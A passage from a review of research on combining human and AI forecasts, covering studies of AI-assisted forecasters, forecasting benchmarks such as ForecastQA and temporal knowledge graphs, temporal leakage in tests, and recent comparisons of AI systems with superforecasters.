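The effect is not comparable with the much smaller d of 0.126 for SAGE as a whole, because one is relative to differences between people and the other to differences in the accuracy of aggregates across questions. A better comparison is with the US intelligence community's earlier tournaments, which had no machine predictions. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores in those tournaments by 6 to 11%. General lessons about probability can evidently help without any advice about models. SAGE's training covered both, so its result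 does not establish that people learned to use the machine better.

### Advice from language models

SAGE's forecasters saw a line on a chart, but people can also discuss a question with a language model. In *AI-augmented predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps forecasters, and whether the model's advice has to be good to help. In November 2023, they asked 991 people to predict six numbers for the end of the year, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December.

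One group could consult GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, instructed to reason like an expert forecaster. A second group had the same model instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to make forecasts. When the researchers asked the two GPT-4-Turbo assistants for predictions, the deliberately poor one was further off on all six questions. It overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the other assistant.

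Yet people with the poor assistant did about as well as people with the good one. Compared with the control group, average errors were 24% lower with the good assistant and 28% lower with the poor one, a difference that was not statistically significant. One question strongly affected this result. It asked for Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, which some people seem to have confused with Bitcoin's price. People with the poor assistant gave far higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the correct answer.

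| Standardized error (lower is better) | Good assistant | Poor assistant | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, all questions | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Individuals, without Bitcoin | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Median forecasts, all questions | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Median forecasts, without Bitcoin | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

Without the Bitcoin question, the good assistant reduced individual errors by 41% and the poor one by 29%, so most of the benefit did not depend on the assistant's quality. Schoenegger and colleagues think that discussing numbers and uncertainty may itself improve people's reasoning. A simpler explanation is that people could enter any number, so even a poor estimate helped those who had no idea of the right scale. SAGE's forecasters had less to gain from poor advice because the answer options already gave them a sense of scale.

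The assistant's quality may matter much more for the crowd's forecasts than for individuals' forecasts. With the Bitcoin question excluded, the poor assistant improved the average individual's forecasts but almost doubled the error of the median forecasts. It probably prevented some wild guesses, which barely affect a median, but pushed many people in the same wrong direction, which a median cannot correct. This evidence is tentative because the researchers decided to exclude the question after seeing the data, and with all six questions included, the poor assistant's group had the best medians.

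Unlike the SAGE studies, this one found no difference in benefit between more and less skilled forecasters. But it measured skill with only three short questions, and it had no group without an assistant.

### Keeping forecasts independent

Seeing even a good prediction can make people's forecasts less useful to a crowd, because everyone who has seen it shares its errors. Language models shown a forecast have a similar problem. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024), two models became 17 to 28% more accurate after seeing the median human forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) found in *When Do Language Models Add Value?* that showing language models an existing forecast, such as a market's, roughly halved what their answers could add to it.

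One way to keep this independent information is to ask people for a forecast before showing them the machine's. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment with this design. Participants play city managers who make an initial forecast, may receive advice from an AI or a human expert, and then submit a final forecast. An aggregator could use the initial forecasts as well as the final ones. Researchers could also calculate α directly, without inferring a prior from another group. For example, someone who starts at 60%, sees a prediction of 80% and ends at 65% has an α of 0.75.

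## Testing language models as forecasters

It helps to know how accurate a language model's forecasts are before adding them to a crowd's. The cleanest test is to ask the model about future events and wait for the outcomes, but that takes weeks or months. Testing it on past events gives results immediately, but they are valid only if nothing reveals the outcomes to the model. Morstatter co-wrote two studies that test models on past events, one using news articles and the other lists of dated facts. Both predate the models that now rival expert forecasters.

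### ForecastQA

*ForecastQA* (Jin, Khanna and colleagues, 2020), which Morstatter wrote with six co-authors, introduced a set of 10,392 questions about news events. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read news articles from 2019 and wrote questions that the articles answered but that would have required a forecast before publication. Other workers checked the questions, and the team dropped 31% of them, either because earlier articles or common sense settled the answer or because even an educated guess was impossible.

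Models could draw on a collection of about 510,000 articles, but for each question they could use only those published before a cutoff date, the first day of the month in which the question's article appeared. For a question about whether European primary schools would admit unvaccinated children around September 2019, the cutoff was 1 September.

The team further trained BERT, an early language model, on 8,210 of the questions and then tested it. In the main setup, software retrieved ten articles for each question, and BERT gave each answer a probability.

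| Forecaster | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 37.8% |
| Best model without articles | 57.6% |
| Best model with ten articles | 60.1% |
| People with ten articles | 71.2% |
| People with web search limited to earlier dates | 79.4% |

The human forecasters were seven graduate students, who answered a sample of 150 questions, with the majority vote taken as the group's answer. They had lived through the events, so the team told them to skip any question they could not answer without hindsight. They skipped 28% of the questions on average. Hindsight may still have influenced some answers, which would make the human figures a little too high.

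BERT had trouble using the right articles as well as finding them. Even when a smaller version received the article that reported the outcome, it chose the correct answer only 76.9% of the time, slightly less often than the students did by forecasting. The most accurate model was also badly overconfident. It got 70.3% of yes-or-no questions right, but its Brier score on them was 0.537, worse than the 0.5 it would have scored by always answering 50%.

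Hindsight could also enter through the wording of the questions. One was "Who will drop Japan as a trading partner in August 2019?", and the answer was South Korea. A forecaster in July would not have known that any country was going to drop Japan. Because the workers knew the outcomes, their wording may have contained hints, and a model trained on thousands of their questions could learn to use those hints. This may partly explain why BERT got 67% of the yes-or-no questions right without seeing any articles.

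### Forecasting from lists of events

In *Temporal Knowledge Graph Forecasting Without Knowledge Using In-Context Learning* (2023), Lee, Ahrabian, Morstatter and two colleagues used a temporal knowledge graph instead of news articles. The graph is a set of dated facts of the form "actor, relation, actor, time", and the task is to fill in the missing part of a future fact, such as where a militia will fight next. Earlier systems had to be trained specifically for this task. Lee and colleagues instead used in-context learning, which means putting examples in a language model's prompt without changing its trained parameters.

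The software begins by collecting up to 100 past facts about the same actor, or about the same actor and relation. It writes them into a prompt in order of date and gives each possible answer a number. The prompt ends with an unfinished fact. The example below, adapted from the paper, uses records of the conflict in Cabo Delgado, a province of Mozambique:

| Day | Actor | Relation | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
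| 568 | Islamist militia | Violence against civilians | 1. Nacate |
| 568 | Islamist militia | Violence against civilians | 3. Meluco |
| 568 | Islamist militia | Battles | 2. Namatil |
| 569 | Islamist militia | Battles | 0. Limala |
| 569 | Islamist militia | Battles | 0. Limala |
| 570 | Islamist militia | Battles | 4. Muatide |
| 571 | Islamist militia | Battles | ? |

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software ranks the places by the probabilities of their answer numbers. If the model gave 35% to "0" (Limala), 30% to "4" (Muatide) and less to the others, Limala would rank first and Muatide second. The places are numbered because a name like Muatide may consist of several tokens, which makes its probability harder to read.

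Two simple rules serve as baselines. Choosing the most frequent answer in the list gives Limala, and choosing the most recent gives Muatide. The table shows how often each method ranked the correct answer first. The figures for GPT-NeoX, an open language model from 2022, are for whichever way of selecting past facts worked better.

| Dataset | GPT-NeoX | Median of five trained systems | Best trained system | Most frequent | Most recent |
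|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEWS14 (political events) | 32.4% | 31.9% | 33.2% | 24.3% | 22.8% |
| ICEWS18 (political events) | 19.6% | 20.9% | 22.3% | 14.1% | 12.0% |
| YAGO (general facts) | 78.7% | 78.7% | 84.5% | 76.6% | 88.6% |
| WIKI (general facts) | 72.1% | 74.7% | 78.6% | 54.9% | 70.1% |
| Cabo Delgado | 32.4% | 32.0% | 44.6% | not reported | not reported |

With no special training, GPT-NeoX came within three percentage points of the median trained system on every dataset. It did worse when it had to build on its own earlier predictions instead of receiving the correct facts after each date. In that setting, it scored 24.7% on ICEWS14, below all four trained systems in the test.

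Lee and colleagues then replaced every name with an arbitrary number. The militia became 0, "battles" became 1 and Limala became 54. This changed the accuracy of GPT-J, a smaller model, by only about 0.4 percentage points on average. Removing the dates reduced accuracy, and shuffling the facts tended to reduce it further. The model was therefore using the order of events and relied very little on what the names meant.

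The result also helps to rule out memory as an explanation. GPT-J's training data included text written after many of the events, so it might have recalled some outcomes from the names, but it could hardly have done so from arbitrary numbers. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model trained to follow instructions, did somewhat better on ICEWS14 with names (18.6%) than with numbers (16.2%). Both scores are below the 24.3% from always choosing the most frequent answer.

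These results are good evidence that language models can find patterns in records of events. But they provide little evidence of how well the models judge new situations, because the method can only choose an answer that already appears in the selected history. If the militia attacked a town for the first time, the model could not predict that town. The scores also depend only on the ranking, so they do not measure whether events given a 35% probability happen 35% of the time.

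### How far repetition goes

On YAGO, choosing the most recent answer beat GPT-NeoX and all five trained systems. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the way the dataset's makers recorded facts that last for years as repeated entries on a timeline. *History Repeats Itself* (Gastinger, Meilicke and colleagues, 2024) tested more broadly how well a method can do by assuming that the past will recur. Its baseline has two settings to adjust and needs no training.

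The baseline combines recency and frequency, since different facts follow different patterns. A footballer's latest club is the best guess for next year's club, but last year's league champion may have been lucky. In *History Repeats Itself*, the example is the German Bundesliga from 2001 to 2009, in which Bayern Munich wins five times and Wolfsburg wins only in 2009. To predict the 2010 champion, one formula gives each past win a weight of

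2^(λ × (year of win − 2010)),

where λ sets how quickly old wins lose value. With λ = 1, the weight halves every year, so Wolfsburg gets 0.5 and Bayern about 0.35. With λ = 0.5, the weight halves every two years, and Bayern leads by about 1.06 to 0.71. With λ = 0, every win counts equally.

In a comparison with 11 published methods on five datasets, the baseline ranked first or third on three of them. Matching specially trained systems is therefore less impressive than it sounds. GPT-NeoX beat the two simple rules by 5 to 8 points on the political datasets, so it did more than repeat the most frequent or most recent answer. Its lead might be smaller against a rule that combines frequency and recency.

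### Temporal leakage

Any test on past events risks temporal leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model. This information can come from the model's training data or from a web page updated after the event. Jin and colleagues left several newer models out of their main ForecastQA comparison because those models' training data included text published after the earliest cutoff dates.

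Even a little leakage can matter when the differences between forecasters are small. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. According to the review *AI forecasting in 2026*, the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111 on questions that had already closed. (These scores and those below use the halved scale, which counts only the "yes" option.) *AIA Forecaster* reports leaked information in 1.65% of search results.

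Even rare leaks could matter, because the system's lead was only 0.003. If leaks revealed the answers to 3% of the questions, and the system would otherwise have scored about 0.11 on those, its average would improve by 0.0033, enough to account for the whole lead. The share of questions affected could be higher than 1.65%, since a system may read many search results for each one. A live test avoided the problem but covered only 64 markets, too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from that of the market consensus.

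Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, looked for leakage more directly. Lu tested 12 models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events after the models' training data ended. For 334 questions, Lu collected news afterward and filtered it by publication date. For the other 130, Lu collected the news on the day each question opened, so later edits could not have contaminated it. The models did about equally well on both sets, which suggests that leakage was limited, though comparing different questions could miss a small effect.

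OpenAI's o3 did best, with a score of 0.135 (lower is better). A human crowd scored 0.149 in an earlier study, but on different questions. Experts whom Metaculus paid to answer some of Lu's questions did significantly better than the models. Lu projected that models would reach the experts' level before May 2027.

### Current models and expert forecasters

On ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute updates continuously, the gap has narrowed faster than that. The test avoids leakage by using only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. A later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported a gap of 0.017 and projected that it would disappear around November 2026.

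By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. AI had matched superforecasters in May on questions that software generates from databases of prices, economic statistics and conflicts. These resemble the quantitative questions that Morstatter thought SAGE answered best. Cassi's system has since become the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Those questions more often concern one-off events.

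"Indistinguishable" does not mean proven equal, and the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust the scores for differences in question difficulty. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new human round for fall 2026. Good Judgment owns the "Superforecaster" trademark and so has an interest in the result, but its *Not So Fast* raises a serious problem with the market questions. Forecasters can see the current market price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

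Copying the market price is hard to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), written under a pseudonym, compared ForecastBench's 527 forecasters with the prices they had received, using data up to 11 August 2026. Among those with enough closed questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. It is therefore hard to tell from the market questions whether a forecaster is skilled or just good at copying the price.

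At least one language model system seems to do more than copy the market's forecasts. On 1,610 prediction market questions, AIA Forecaster was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two gave better forecasts than the market alone. A system that only copied the market would add nothing to a hybrid forecast that already includes it.

Metaculus has compared bots with people more recently. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, on a scale where 0 means a tie, and chance could easily explain that gap. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. They still took the top four places in the individual ranking. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so weak forecasters can lower a bot team's score too.

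AI systems are thus roughly level with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that they equal or beat top humans but are weaker in some areas, including conditional questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. Models did significantly worse on these about a year earlier, and researchers Alexander consulted thought that models were still behind top superforecasters.

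Another is progress in AI itself, which both people and machines have repeatedly underestimated. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one. Alexander describes similar underestimates every year.

### Forecasting inside organizations

Most of these tests use questions that outsiders can answer from public information. In *Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines*, Gurney, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) instead consider how a military or business organization could combine forecasts from its own staff and machines during an operation. They propose research but report no trial.

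The proposal starts from the premise that people in such organizations know different things and cannot always share them. For example, soldiers in the field can see local conditions that their commanders cannot, and the commanders may know classified details of the mission. Each person would independently give a probability and the reasons for it, and software would combine the forecasts and correct for likely biases.

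Gurney and colleagues identify several obstacles. The software would need plenty of clean data from the right setting. Records from one computer network, for example, may be of little use for detecting intrusions in another. The software would also have to recognize unusual cases and pass them to people, who would have to know when to trust it.

The paper does not discuss language models. A related project, also called Operational Collective Intelligence and funded by the US Office of Naval Research, aims to use them "to train and scale forecasters" in very large organizations, according to Morstatter's homepage.

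Gurney and colleagues also cite a study in which people estimated companies' earnings. When they could see public information, they gave too little weight to what they knew privately. Their individual estimates became more accurate, but the crowd's became less accurate. A language model that trained or advised a whole organization could have the same effect.
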